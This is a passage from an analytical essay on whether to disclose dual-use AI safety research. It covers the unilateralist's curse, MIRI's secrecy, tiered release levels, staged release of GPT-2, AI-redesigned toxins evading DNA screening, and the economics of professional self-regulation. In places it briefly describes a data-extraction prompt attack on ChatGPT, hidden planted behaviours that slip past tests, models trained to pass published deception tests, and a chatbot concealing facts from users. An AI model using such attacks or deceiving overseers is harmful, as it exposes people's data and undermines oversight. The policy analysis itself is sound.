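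Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a possible example. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at an American magazine, the *Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb, but thought secrecy had left nuclear policy to a small elite without proper public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too early to judge whether the staff were right.

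The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Suppose that 20 groups discover the same harmful result, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all 20 judge it correctly is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent. The chance that at least one group publishes it is therefore

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Each group is right 95 per cent of the time, and yet the harmful result will probably come out.

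Giving every group a veto creates the opposite error. Suppose the result is useful, and each group has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. The same calculation then gives a 64 per cent chance that at least one group blocks publication. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse, and compare it to the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

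Both figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. But AI safety researchers read much of the same work and share many assumptions, so they will often be wrong together. If all 20 groups always made the same mistake, the chance of error would be 5 per cent under either rule. The true figure is probably between 5 and 64 per cent.

A rule between these extremes can do much better. If at least three of the 20 groups had to approve a result before anyone published it, the chance of releasing the harmful one would fall to about 8 per cent, again assuming independent mistakes. At least three groups would almost always approve the useful result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote, which would do better still under the same assumption. But the groups have to know about one another to hold a vote, and they may have to share the dangerous result to discuss it. A group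 that loses the vote can still publish.

Groups that cannot communicate can still correct for the curse. Each can imagine that it is the most optimistic of all the groups holding the result and ask whether it would still publish. In a simple model by Bostrom and colleagues, a lone group should act if it estimates that the value of acting is above zero. With two groups, the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations of their estimation errors, and with four it rises to 1.

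Bostrom and colleagues also raise the objection to their own advice that much historical progress came from people who defied their peers. In 1971, for example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to it would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a blog post written in reply, treats this concession as a serious problem for the whole argument. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by saying that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. They add that a vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg.

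Who gets to vote is especially important for safety methods. If the staff of an AI company voted on whether to reveal that its chatbot conceals a massacre from users, they would probably vote differently from those users. Deferring to colleagues is a sensible precaution against releasing a dangerous method too quickly, but it also protects colleagues who are misusing such a method.

### MIRI's policy of nondisclosure

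The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI safety, adopted a much more cautious default. Most scientists publish a result unless they have a reason to withhold it, but MIRI (2018) announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would let people think clearly about alignment, and it argued that nobody could predict how others might use them. It compared two older mathematical ideas. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors in a calculation, and discovering it does nothing to make computers faster. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine-learning methods that can. A successful theory of alignment might resemble either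 one, and it could take years to find out which. MIRI could still publish later if it waited, but it could not undo publication.

MIRI also thought that secrecy would help its staff think. Researchers reported that they shied away from ideas when they did not yet know whether sharing them would be safe. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussion would stay private. The new policy let them develop an idea before judging whether it was safe to release. This benefit is plausible, though the evidence comes from MIRI's own staff.

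MIRI expected its secrecy policy to have serious drawbacks. The policy would make it harder to recruit researchers and get useful criticism, and donors would have less evidence that MIRI's work deserved support. Outsiders working on the same problems would lose a collaborator and might waste time rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that this research had largely failed to make the progress it had hoped for. It later turned mainly to policy and public communication. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure, since speculative research often fails. But MIRI published little of the work, so other researchers cannot easily learn why it failed, and they cannot tell whether secrecy kept anything dangerous from people who would misuse it.

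### The dispute over interpretability

Nate Soares, who had signed MIRI's policy, later made a narrower case for secrecy in interpretability research. This debate is mainly about the worry that explaining how models work will also help engineers make them more capable, and less about misuse.

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) supported interpretability research and thought the field still needed to grow in the open. But he predicted that if the field came to understand models well enough to make a real difference to safety, it would first find ways to make them much more capable. He thought researchers should keep such insights private from that point. He favoured a network of people from different organisations who would share their findings with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought that people who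 want more secrecy should seek it first for research that directly aims to make models more capable.

The evidence that interpretability speeds up AI is limited. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) found two papers on making models more capable whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads had been a core motivation. Induction heads are parts of a network that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of very few other gains from interpretability, but they warn that this may only mean that the tools are still weak, because a tool good enough to help with alignment would probably also help engineers improve a model.

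The answer also depends on what counts as interpretability. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts counts informal analysis of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate different parts of a text. He credits the long study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models.

Hobbhahn and Chan would decide case by case, weighing how much a result helps alignment against how much it could advance capabilities. A basic insight into how networks work calls for the most caution. A new probe is usually less risky, and further evidence for a known finding carries very little risk. They would show the riskiest work to a few trusted people first and publish the rest widely. They expect a small number of papers to account for most of the good and harm, so a researcher who has safely published five minor results has learned little about whether to publish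 a major one.

This test requires considerable foresight, and the researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted disagreed about how much anyone has. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought it worth asking whether a result would directly help someone build more capable models without improving anyone's understanding of them. He considered the indirect effects too hard to track and worried that thinking about them would paralyse researchers. Another contributor, Lucius, thought that alignment would require enough understanding to write by hand a program roughly as good as GPT-2, and that this would carry a high risk of large gains in capability. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, pointed out that many techniques that make a model easier to understand also make it perform worse, which is a reason to publish them. He added that it may often be better to avoid work that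 is too risky to publish.

A method that is unlikely to advance capabilities can still be misused. The probe that infers a user's politics from conversations about recipes would not make any model more capable, so it would easily pass Hobbhahn and Chan's test. A reviewer who used only that test would release the probe publicly, and secret police could then use it.

### The case for openness

A commenter on Soares's post argued that people underestimate the downside of secrecy when they imagine interpretability as a search for one great insight. The commenter sees it as also a set of tools, which improve when thousands of people use them, complain and make small repairs, as happened with early cars. Soares's network could not provide that many users. The commenter would accept more capable models arriving six months sooner if everyone could look inside their models fairly easily.

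Open publication also exposes mistakes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much to compare directly. If both teams had kept their work private, each could have kept relying on its own conclusion. The paper adds that developers of medical AI and autonomous systems make little use of such findings because they cannot certify the findings as valid.

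Hobbhahn and Chan expect researchers to check their work more carefully when they know others will read it. They also note that private circles tend to exclude newcomers and people with few connections. A student at a small university who might have found the flaw in a safety test would never receive the draft.

Secrecy can also backfire by changing who leads the field. Another commenter on Soares's post pointed out that the researchers most worried about AI are the most likely to withhold their results. Less worried researchers would keep sharing theirs and might then build the most advanced systems. This objection applies more strongly to voluntary secrecy than to a rule that binds everyone.

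### How the balance changes with the type of misuse

Secrecy is most justified when misusers could not easily find a method themselves but could readily apply it once published, and defenders could do little in response. Safeguard removal is an example. MIRI's default of nondisclosure would prevent such a method from being published just because nobody had thought hard about whether it should be. But this protection requires every group that has the method to keep it secret, and it weakens as others rediscover the method.

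Secrecy does not stop insiders from misusing a method. In the formula, $k$ is 1 for a developer that already has the method, so the last term is zero. Publication can only help that developer's potential victims, if they learn something they can use. The slant test would help them, because anyone who can chat with the model can run it. A description of Constitutional AI without the company's own principles would help them much less.

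Publication can also give insiders at other developers the means to misuse a technique. Suppose one company discovers how to hide a planted behaviour so well that ordinary tests miss it. If it publishes the technique, every other developer can copy it, but researchers can also start looking for ways to detect it. If it stays silent, only that company can use the technique, but nobody outside knows that ordinary tests are unreliable. The company could perhaps warn people that the tests fail without explaining how to make them fail.

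Soares's network would have a similar weakness. Its members would promise not to advance capabilities, but that promise would not prevent a member's employer from using a shared tool to censor or profile its users. Outsiders would know too little about the tool to recognise its effects.

The strongest argument for openness is that it guards against false assurance, since critics cannot find the flaws in a test they have not seen. But Hobbhahn and Chan warn of "leaking the alignment test set": if researchers publish all their tests for deception, developers may train models to pass them, and those models may still deceive people in ways the tests do not cover. They recommend keeping some tests private. A developer can do this and still publish what its tests are meant to measure, how they work in general, and which models failed them.

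### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

Large AI companies can withhold research for reasons that have little to do with misuse. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Under the new rules, "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher on the 2017 paper in which Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

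Some researchers left DeepMind because they could not publish. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers (ZDNet Korea, 2025), but insiders told the Financial Times that papers on generative AI had become practically impossible to release.

The sources said the purpose was to protect Google's lead over its competitors. A commercial embargo may also delay some misuse, but only by accident, since it can hold back harmless papers and miss dangerous ones that have no commercial value. The probe that infers people's politics, for example, might count as "strategic" only if Google wanted to use it to sell something.

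Two of the reported cases are more troubling than the delay. According to El Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, an Arabic account of the report, DeepMind stopped a paper suggesting that its Gemini model was less capable and less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4. Knowing that one model is less safe than another probably wouldn't help an attacker much, and customers choosing between the two would have wanted to know. If the account is right, withholding the paper contributed to false assurance about Gemini, even if Google never made a false statement about it.

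DeepMind also reportedly blocked a study of security flaws in ChatGPT because it feared that OpenAI would see publication as a hostile act. A person close to DeepMind said it does not block security research, and gives companies a chance to fix flaws before it publishes them. Giving OpenAI that chance would be the right policy for this study, because OpenAI can patch ChatGPT in a way that isn't possible for a model whose weights are public. But fixing the flaws would not remove the fear of offending a competitor.

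Safety researchers at the large companies have continued to publish some of their work. In January 2025, staff from DeepMind and Anthropic published a research agenda, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), with researchers at universities and non-profits. It appeared before the reports about DeepMind's stricter rules, so it offers little evidence of how those rules have affected safety research since. Outsiders can count the papers a company publishes, but they usually learn about the ones it blocks only when somebody talks to a journalist.

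## Releasing only part of a method

The committee that reviewed the probe paper published it without the file that sorts people by party, but let vetted researchers apply for that file. Researchers can also hold material back until a set date, or report a flaw first to the people who can fix it. These arrangements are meant to keep a method from people who would misuse it while letting outsiders check it, and they often do one better than the other.

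### Four levels of release

The ECAISA code sorts releases into four levels, which Navaie defines by what researchers make available. The rest of the table follows from those definitions.

| Level | What researchers withhold | From whom | For how long | What a reader can still verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Nothing, except data the law protects | Nobody | Not applicable | The whole result, by rerunning the work |
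| L1, public with redactions | Risky prompts, weights or attack details | Everyone outside the team | At least until the review date | The reasoning and the published totals |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material of any kind | Everyone except vetted testers | As long as the restriction lasts | The testers' reports, if they may publish them |
| L3, delayed release | Sensitive material of any kind | Everyone outside the team | Until a set date or condition | At first, only that the material exists and why it is secret |

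Suppose a team plants a hidden fault in 50 models and reports that its auditing method found the fault in 45 of them. At L0, anyone can rerun the audit, but they can also copy the faulty models. At L1, the team publishes the auditing method but withholds the instructions for planting faults, so readers can try the method on other models but cannot confirm the figure of 45. At L2, two outside laboratories receive the faulty models and report what they find, and at L3, readers have to wait for the release.

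Researchers can combine the levels. A higher-numbered level does not always mean more secrecy, since a delayed release eventually hides nothing. Navaie also wants researchers to publish hash manifests. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. If a team publishes the hashes now and the models next year, readers can check that nobody altered the models in between, but they cannot tell from the hashes whether the team tested its method fairly.

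Navaie compares the scheme to the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing process secret but publish trial protocols and side effects. The comparison works best when the evidence is separate from the dangerous part. In the example the two are not separate, because finding 45 faults is impressive only if the faults were hard to find, and a reader needs the recipe to judge that.

### GPT-2 and its copies

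OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million weights to 1.5 billion. It published a paper on the design and released the smallest model. It withheld the three larger models, the training text and the training code because of the fears described earlier about fake news and fake reviews. It released the second-smallest model in May, the next in August and the largest in November.

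OpenAI used the intervals to gather evidence. It gave several universities early access under legal agreements, an arrangement that resembles L2. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of news articles the models had written. On a ten-point scale, the second-largest model scored 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release the largest model.

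Other people built their own copies before OpenAI released the full model. The paper explained that the training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, so anyone could collect similar text. The two Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, collected their own, adapted the code for Grover and published a 1.5-billion-weight model in August. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. Another student, Connor Leahy in Munich, had announced in June that he would release a copy, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

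When OpenAI released the largest model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have prevented some misuse, or the original fear may have been exaggerated, and we can't tell which from this episode. A small, skilled team was able to rebuild the model from a published description within about six months. The delay probably worked better against people who could run a finished model but not train one.

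### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences. In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft used freely available AI tools to redesign harmful proteins, such as the poison ricin, so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but their predicted shapes stayed much the same. Existing screening tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on the website of Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The researchers worked only on computers, and a later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the design tools may not yet be able to preserve a protein's function while evading the updated screening.

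The researchers treated the problem like a software flaw. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), they worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to test and repair the screening tools, and went public only after the patches were in wide use. Microsoft Research lists a preprint from December 2024, and *Science* published the paper in October 2025.

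Publication raised a second problem, because the data and software behind the paper could help someone design around the patches. Government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts disagreed about what to do. Some wanted everything published so that others could build on the work, and others wanted restraint. The researchers gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, which shares it as follows:

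- *Who can apply.* Any researcher can, by stating their identity, affiliation and intended use.
- *Who decides.* A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request and admits only legitimate scientists doing relevant research.
- *What they receive.* The material is in tiers, from low-risk summaries to complete software. Successful applicants first sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.
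- *Who pays.* Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently.

IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and another organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft believes *Science* is the first leading journal to endorse tiered access for an information hazard.

An endowment is a sensible way to pay for this, because a sponsor that has already handed over the money has less leverage over the committee than one that renews its grant every year. But the arrangement is not fully independent, since IBBIS staff have also taken part in the research. Someone who suspected a mistake in Microsoft's results would have to ask Microsoft's research partner for the data.

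The follow-up study illustrates what an ordinary reader can check without applying for access. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) examined whether a criminal could evade screening by ordering a redesigned gene in small pieces. They cut 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 fragments and submitted them to four patched tools. Two tools worked well on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), the length that the US government wants tools to handle by October 2026. Of the other two, one missed many dangerous fragments and the other raised too many false alarms, though newer versions did better.

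The data are again available only through IBBIS, but the published methods show that the researchers used only sequences that at least three of the four tools had already detected when intact. This was reasonable, because they wanted to know whether cutting up a sequence would hide it. But it means the results provide little evidence about redesigned sequences that most of the tools had missed from the start.

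Wittmann and colleagues refer to the tools' makers only as Providers 1 to 4. They warn that the range in performance is a risk for DNA companies choosing a tool, but a company cannot learn from the paper which one to avoid. Naming the weakest tool might also have told criminals which DNA companies to order from. The omission therefore helps protect the public from attackers, but it also spares a supplier embarrassment, and readers cannot tell which reason mattered more.

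### Telling developers about flaws first

Security researchers have argued since the 1990s about how to reveal a flaw. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes the two main positions. Supporters of full disclosure publish at once, to warn users and force the company to act. Supporters of coordinated disclosure (the "responsible disclosure" that OpenAI invoked for GPT-2) tell the company first. ECAISA has no separate level for coordinated disclosure, but it amounts to L2 for the company followed by L3 for everyone else.

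The method has worked for some flaws in AI systems. In 2023 a team that included researchers at Google DeepMind discovered that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, would eventually print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later. OpenAI could block the request, but the researchers pointed out that this stopped only one way of extracting the text, which the model had still memorised. Unlike a software patch, a filter on a language model may block only the known prompt and leave the flaw in place.

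Most researchers had no such clear route. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argued that the reporting of AI flaws lagged far behind practice in software security, and made three proposals. Researchers should use a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. Developers should accept reports about a wide range of flaws, and promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. A central body should pass each report to everyone the flaw affects, because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on others' models.

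Without a central body, a researcher who finds a flaw shared by many models has to contact every developer herself. She also has to decide when to publish if one company repairs its model in a week and another never replies. A central body could set one deadline for all of them, as similar organisations already do for software.

Companies have since adopted parts of this. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that could get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Google began a reward programme for AI flaws that October, but excluded prompts that only get a model to say something it should refuse, and asked people to report those through the product. These programmes give companies useful reports but do less for outsiders, because a tester bound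 by confidentiality cannot tell customers that a flaw is still there.

All this concerns flaws a developer wants to fix. If a researcher finds that a chatbot slants its answers because its owner wants it to, 90 days' notice may only give the owner time to hide the slant better. The researcher would do more good by sending the evidence to an independent body first, so that the owner could not deny the slant later.

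### Access rules for pathogen data

Researchers can also restrict the material from which others would build a dangerous tool. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, proposed this for biology in *Science* in February 2026. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed controls on such data after a meeting to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference. A companion paper has the details. In it, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, divide biological data into five levels:

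| Level | Typical data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | Genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with a log of use |
| 2 | Measurements of how animal viruses jump between species or survive outdoors | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Measurements of what makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist drugs | Approval of the particular use |
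| 4 | Measurements of altered viruses more dangerous than the natural ones | Screening in advance |

The case for restricting data comes partly from Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA from all kinds of life. Its developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi out of the training data, and the model predicted the behavior of human viruses poorly. But when some of the companion paper's authors trained it further on human viruses, it got better at this and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Anyone with the published model and the right data can therefore undo the developers' precaution.

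At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that passed a check could leave. OpenSAFELY in England already handles health records this way. Scientists could not take away the weights of models they had trained on the most hazardous data. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that existing environments are not yet proven to support very large training runs.

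An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would cover only new data and apply to private as well as publicly funded laboratories. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline.

Bloomfield and colleagues want rules so specific that scientists need little judgement to apply them. They criticise earlier policy on dual-use research for relying on what was "reasonably anticipated", but their own draft definitions use the same phrase. They leave the board to replace it with named virus families and quantities of data. The scheme also assumes that a model needs specialised measurements to learn dangerous skills. If future models can learn the same skills from ordinary sequences, the levels will have to change.

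Restricting data would work poorly for many AI safety methods. Data on dangerous viruses take expensive laboratories to produce, so a restriction can keep them scarce. Training the probe took only a few hundred conversations with people whose politics were known, and a political party could collect those in a week.

### When readers can rebuild the missing part

A redaction is useless if readers can work out what was removed. GPT-2 is the clearest example. AI is making this problem worse. Happe and colleagues note that language models can already turn a compiled program back into readable source code, so a company that releases a tool but keeps its source code private may be hiding little.

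The usual remedy is to treat secrecy as temporary and use the time it provides. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) make this argument about AI for biology in *The time window before biological AI spreads*. They call the period before general release an "embargo window" and write that it matters only if people can fix problems during it.

Their main example comes from computer security. In 2026, Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release and gave it to about 50 partners, who used it to look for software flaws. According to Anthropic, they found more than 10,000 serious ones. It then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Trump and colleagues warn that searches on this scale can find flaws faster than people can fix them, so even a well-used delay may be too short.

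Delaying publication helps less when there is no flaw to patch. If researchers postponed publishing a cheaper method for training a chatbot to avoid political topics, the chatbot's future users could not install a patch in the meantime. The researchers could, however, use the delay to develop a test for political slant and publish it with the method. A team could also check its redactions by asking a competent colleague to rebuild the method from the edited paper. If the colleague succeeds in two weeks, the team can expect the redactions to keep the method secret for roughly that long.

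### Who gets through the vetting

Controlled access requires someone to decide who is trustworthy, and the quickest test is whether an applicant works for a respected institution. BioData Catalyst, an American platform for medical data, accepts applications only from senior researchers with permanent posts, so a student has to ask a professor. *Know your scientist* proposes that research institutions vouch for people who want to use biological AI tools, an approach adapted from the identity checks banks run on customers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for life sciences* is open to vetted organisations that explain who they are and what they plan to do.

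These rules exist for a good reason, since a university can discipline an employee who breaks an agreement. But they exclude freelance auditors, small charities and many scientists in poorer countries. This matters a great deal for AI safety methods, because the person most likely to recognise political censorship may be an exiled journalist with no institution. A company that vets its own critics can also reject them without giving the real reason.

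Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, would match the checks to the danger, so that users of low-risk tools face few obstacles. Trump and colleagues would judge applicants by their role, competence and accountability instead of their prestige, and would include qualified institutions outside the developer's own country. Bloomfield and colleagues report complaints that committees controlling access to human genetic data took months and made decisions that seemed arbitrary, with little chance of appeal. They want deadlines, appeals to an independent body and public money for a secure platform that small laboratories could afford.

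Technology can sometimes make vetting unnecessary. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes SecureDNA, a free system that encrypts both a customer's order and a list of dangerous sequences, then compares them in encrypted form, so a DNA company can use the list without being able to read it. An AI developer could do something similar with a hidden safety test by letting anyone submit a model and receive a score. People who submitted many slightly different models might still work out what the test measures, so the developer would have to limit the number of attempts.

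### Weights that nobody can recall

Coordinated disclosure depends on someone being able to fix the flaw, and nobody can fix copies of published weights that people have already downloaded. The developer can release a corrected version, but anyone who wants to misuse the model has good reason to keep the old one.

The remedies therefore have to come before release. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the US government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before launch, mainly to look for cybersecurity risks. Trump and colleagues think 30 days is reasonable for software but too short for biology, where an assessment may take months. Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling the data needed to retrain a model for harm, which could make publishing the weights safer. Such controls would not have helped with censorship, because the data are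 so easy to make.

Once a faulty model has been released, the central body that Longpre and colleagues propose could warn the companies that host copies of it, and those companies could add their own filters. But the body could do nothing about a copy on a private computer.

### Restrictions that outlast their reasons

People who impose a restriction often have little reason to lift it. Reviewing old decisions takes work, and an official who releases something harmful gets more blame than one who keeps something harmless restricted. Trump and colleagues add that an embargo can protect a developer from competition or legal liability, which gives the developer a reason to extend it.

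ECAISA's review dates and appeals are one remedy. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, because doctors and scientists would need the data quickly. Trump and colleagues want developers to write down, before an embargo starts, what evidence will end it and who will decide whether that evidence is good enough.

The wording of a condition for release matters more than having one, because outsiders need to be able to check whether it has been met. Microsoft and its partners waited until DNA companies had widely adopted the patches, which an outsider could in principle confirm by asking the companies. With a promise to publish "when the risk has fallen", outsiders have nothing to check, and whoever wanted the secrecy decides when it ends.

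## How medicine and engineering police their members

Universities can discipline researchers who break the terms of controlled access. Doctors and some engineers also answer to a licensing body, which can stop them from practising for any employer. AI safety researchers answer only to their employers, funders and publishers. Some people want AI engineering to become a profession like medicine, so it matters how well the older professions have controlled their members.

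### Why professions police themselves

A shopper can inspect clothes before buying them and judge a wine by drinking it, but car repairs are harder to judge. A driver can tell that her car is running again, but not whether it needed the new part on the bill or whether the mechanic fitted one. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for goods and services like this, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after the purchase.

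Sellers of credence goods can cheat by doing too much, doing too little, or charging for work they never did. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This difference is consistent with surgeons recommending fewer unnecessary operations to people who could recognize them, but doctors' families may also have been healthier.

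Economists use the term in two ways. Dulleck and colleagues apply it to goods like repairs, where buyers don't know what they need but usually notice whether the problem goes away. Others apply it to goods whose quality stays hidden, such as tuna from boats that avoid harming dolphins. A shopper may know that she wants this tuna, but she can't taste the difference. Claims about AI safety mostly fall into the second group. A student who asks a chatbot about a massacre knows that he wants an honest answer, but he may never find out whether he got one.

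Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, argued that many of medicine's unusual customs developed because patients have trouble judging their treatment. A patient knows much less than her doctor about what a treatment will do, and with a severe illness she has little chance to learn from experience. Ideally she would buy insurance that paid out whenever treatment failed, but nobody sells it, so she needs another reason to believe that the doctor is using his knowledge for her benefit. Doctors therefore avoided advertising and open price competition, and patients expected their advice to ignore the doctor's own income. In Arrow's view, the obligation to give the best treatment is part of what a doctor sells, although the buyer can't fully inspect it. Other people also rely on this obligation when they accept a doctor's certificate that someone is ill.

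Licensing supports this trust by setting a minimum standard for entry. Arrow listed two alternatives. The state or a private body can certify good practitioners without banning the rest, or buyers can choose for themselves. He thought the choice among the three should depend on how hard it is for buyers to judge quality and how much harm their mistakes would do.

Arrow acknowledged that licensing reduces the supply of doctors, raises prices, and reserves for doctors some simple tasks that cheaper staff could do. Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets had blamed restricted entry for doctors' high incomes. Arrow accepted that existing doctors gained from it, but thought public demand for protection explained the rules better than a plot to raise incomes. He also acknowledged that a licence guarantees only that a doctor was trained, not that the doctor will keep up as medicine changes.

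Buyers might instead protect themselves by avoiding sellers who have treated them badly. Dulleck and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 936 people, who played buyers and sellers. Each buyer needed either a cheap treatment or an expensive one, and only the seller learned which. The researchers ran 16 versions of the market, varying whether buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, whether sellers competed, whether sellers could charge for a treatment they had not provided, and whether they could provide an inadequate one.

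Reputation made little difference. Competition lowered prices, but sellers still frequently provided inadequate treatment when the rules let them. Liability helped most, but in this experiment it meant that the rules made inadequate treatment impossible. A real court or professional body must first detect bad work, which is hard with a credence good.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

Someone who cares only about money will misuse a method whenever the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. With a gain of $g$, a penalty of $F$ and a chance of detection of $p$, misuse pays if

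$$g > pF.$$

To deter a violation, the penalty has to exceed $g/p$, where $g$ is the gain from the violation and $p$ is the chance of detection. Suppose an AI company expects to earn an extra 10 million dollars by advertising a safety test that it knows to be flawed. If the chance of detection is 2 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 500 million dollars, which is 50 times the gain. At 20 per cent, a penalty above 50 million would be enough.

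A licence raises the maximum penalty for misconduct by giving a person more to lose. Suppose a doctor would lose 2 million dollars in future earnings if a medical board ended her career. At a 2 per cent chance of detection, that threat deters her from fraud worth less than 40,000 dollars. An AI researcher who loses his job for misconduct but finds a similar one within months might lose 100,000 dollars. At the same chance of detection, that deters him only from misconduct worth less than 2,000 dollars.

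Few people make this calculation, and many would not cheat even if they were certain of getting away with it. The condition describes companies better, since they routinely compare costs with revenue. It also suggests that improving detection does most good where detection is rare, because raising the chance of being caught from 2 to 4 per cent halves the penalty needed to deter cheating.

### Why a self-regulator may be lenient

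A profession understands its own work, so it can often investigate its members more cheaply than a government could, but it also has reasons to treat them leniently. In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) studied this conflict with a mathematical model of financial agents who might cheat their customers.

In the model, a customer's investment does well or badly, and only the agent sees which. After a good result, he can report a bad one and keep the difference. Suppose a good result is worth 50 more than a bad one. If nobody checks, the customer has to promise the agent at least 50 out of a good result, or he will do better by lying. If inspectors check half of all the bad results that agents report, and a liar they catch loses everything, lying brings in only 25 on average, so a fee of 25 keeps him honest. (This simplified example ignores the agents'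 dislike of risk, which the model includes.)

Checks reduce what customers have to pay agents. An organisation that agents set up to regulate themselves will check less often than customers would choose, and it gives considerable market power to agents who would otherwise compete.

A government can change this by threatening to investigate as well. Suppose it wants inspectors to check 40 per cent of the reported bad results. If the self-regulator checks 10 per cent, the government will check the other 30. But government checks cost more, and agents bear part of that cost, so the self-regulator does better by checking the full 40 per cent itself, which is just enough to keep the government away. An experiment in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (2016) supported the model's predictions.

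All this assumes that the government can see how strict the self-regulator is before deciding what to do. In *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, van Koten (2018) considered the case where the government can see only what the self-regulator announces. The self-regulator then has an incentive to announce strict checks and carry out fewer. In the resulting equilibrium, the self-regulator does no checks and the government does them all at a higher cost. Van Koten's experiments supported this prediction. He recommends fairly light supervision, in which the government verifies that the self-regulator does what it announced and penalises it if it does not. He also cites work by Núñez showing that self-regulators can have an incentive to cover up violations they have found.

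Self-policing may weaken other safeguards too. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) presents a later model in which a self-regulator's investigations can displace reputational penalties and leave customers worse off. For example, a customer might trust anyone who belongs to the profession and stop asking how a particular member has behaved.

An AI company's voluntary safety policy resembles the situation van Koten studied. Officials can read the company's promises but usually can't see how carefully it tests its models. If his result carries over, officials would gain more from the power to check whether the company keeps its promises than from persuading it to make stricter ones.

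### Doctors' duty to report colleagues

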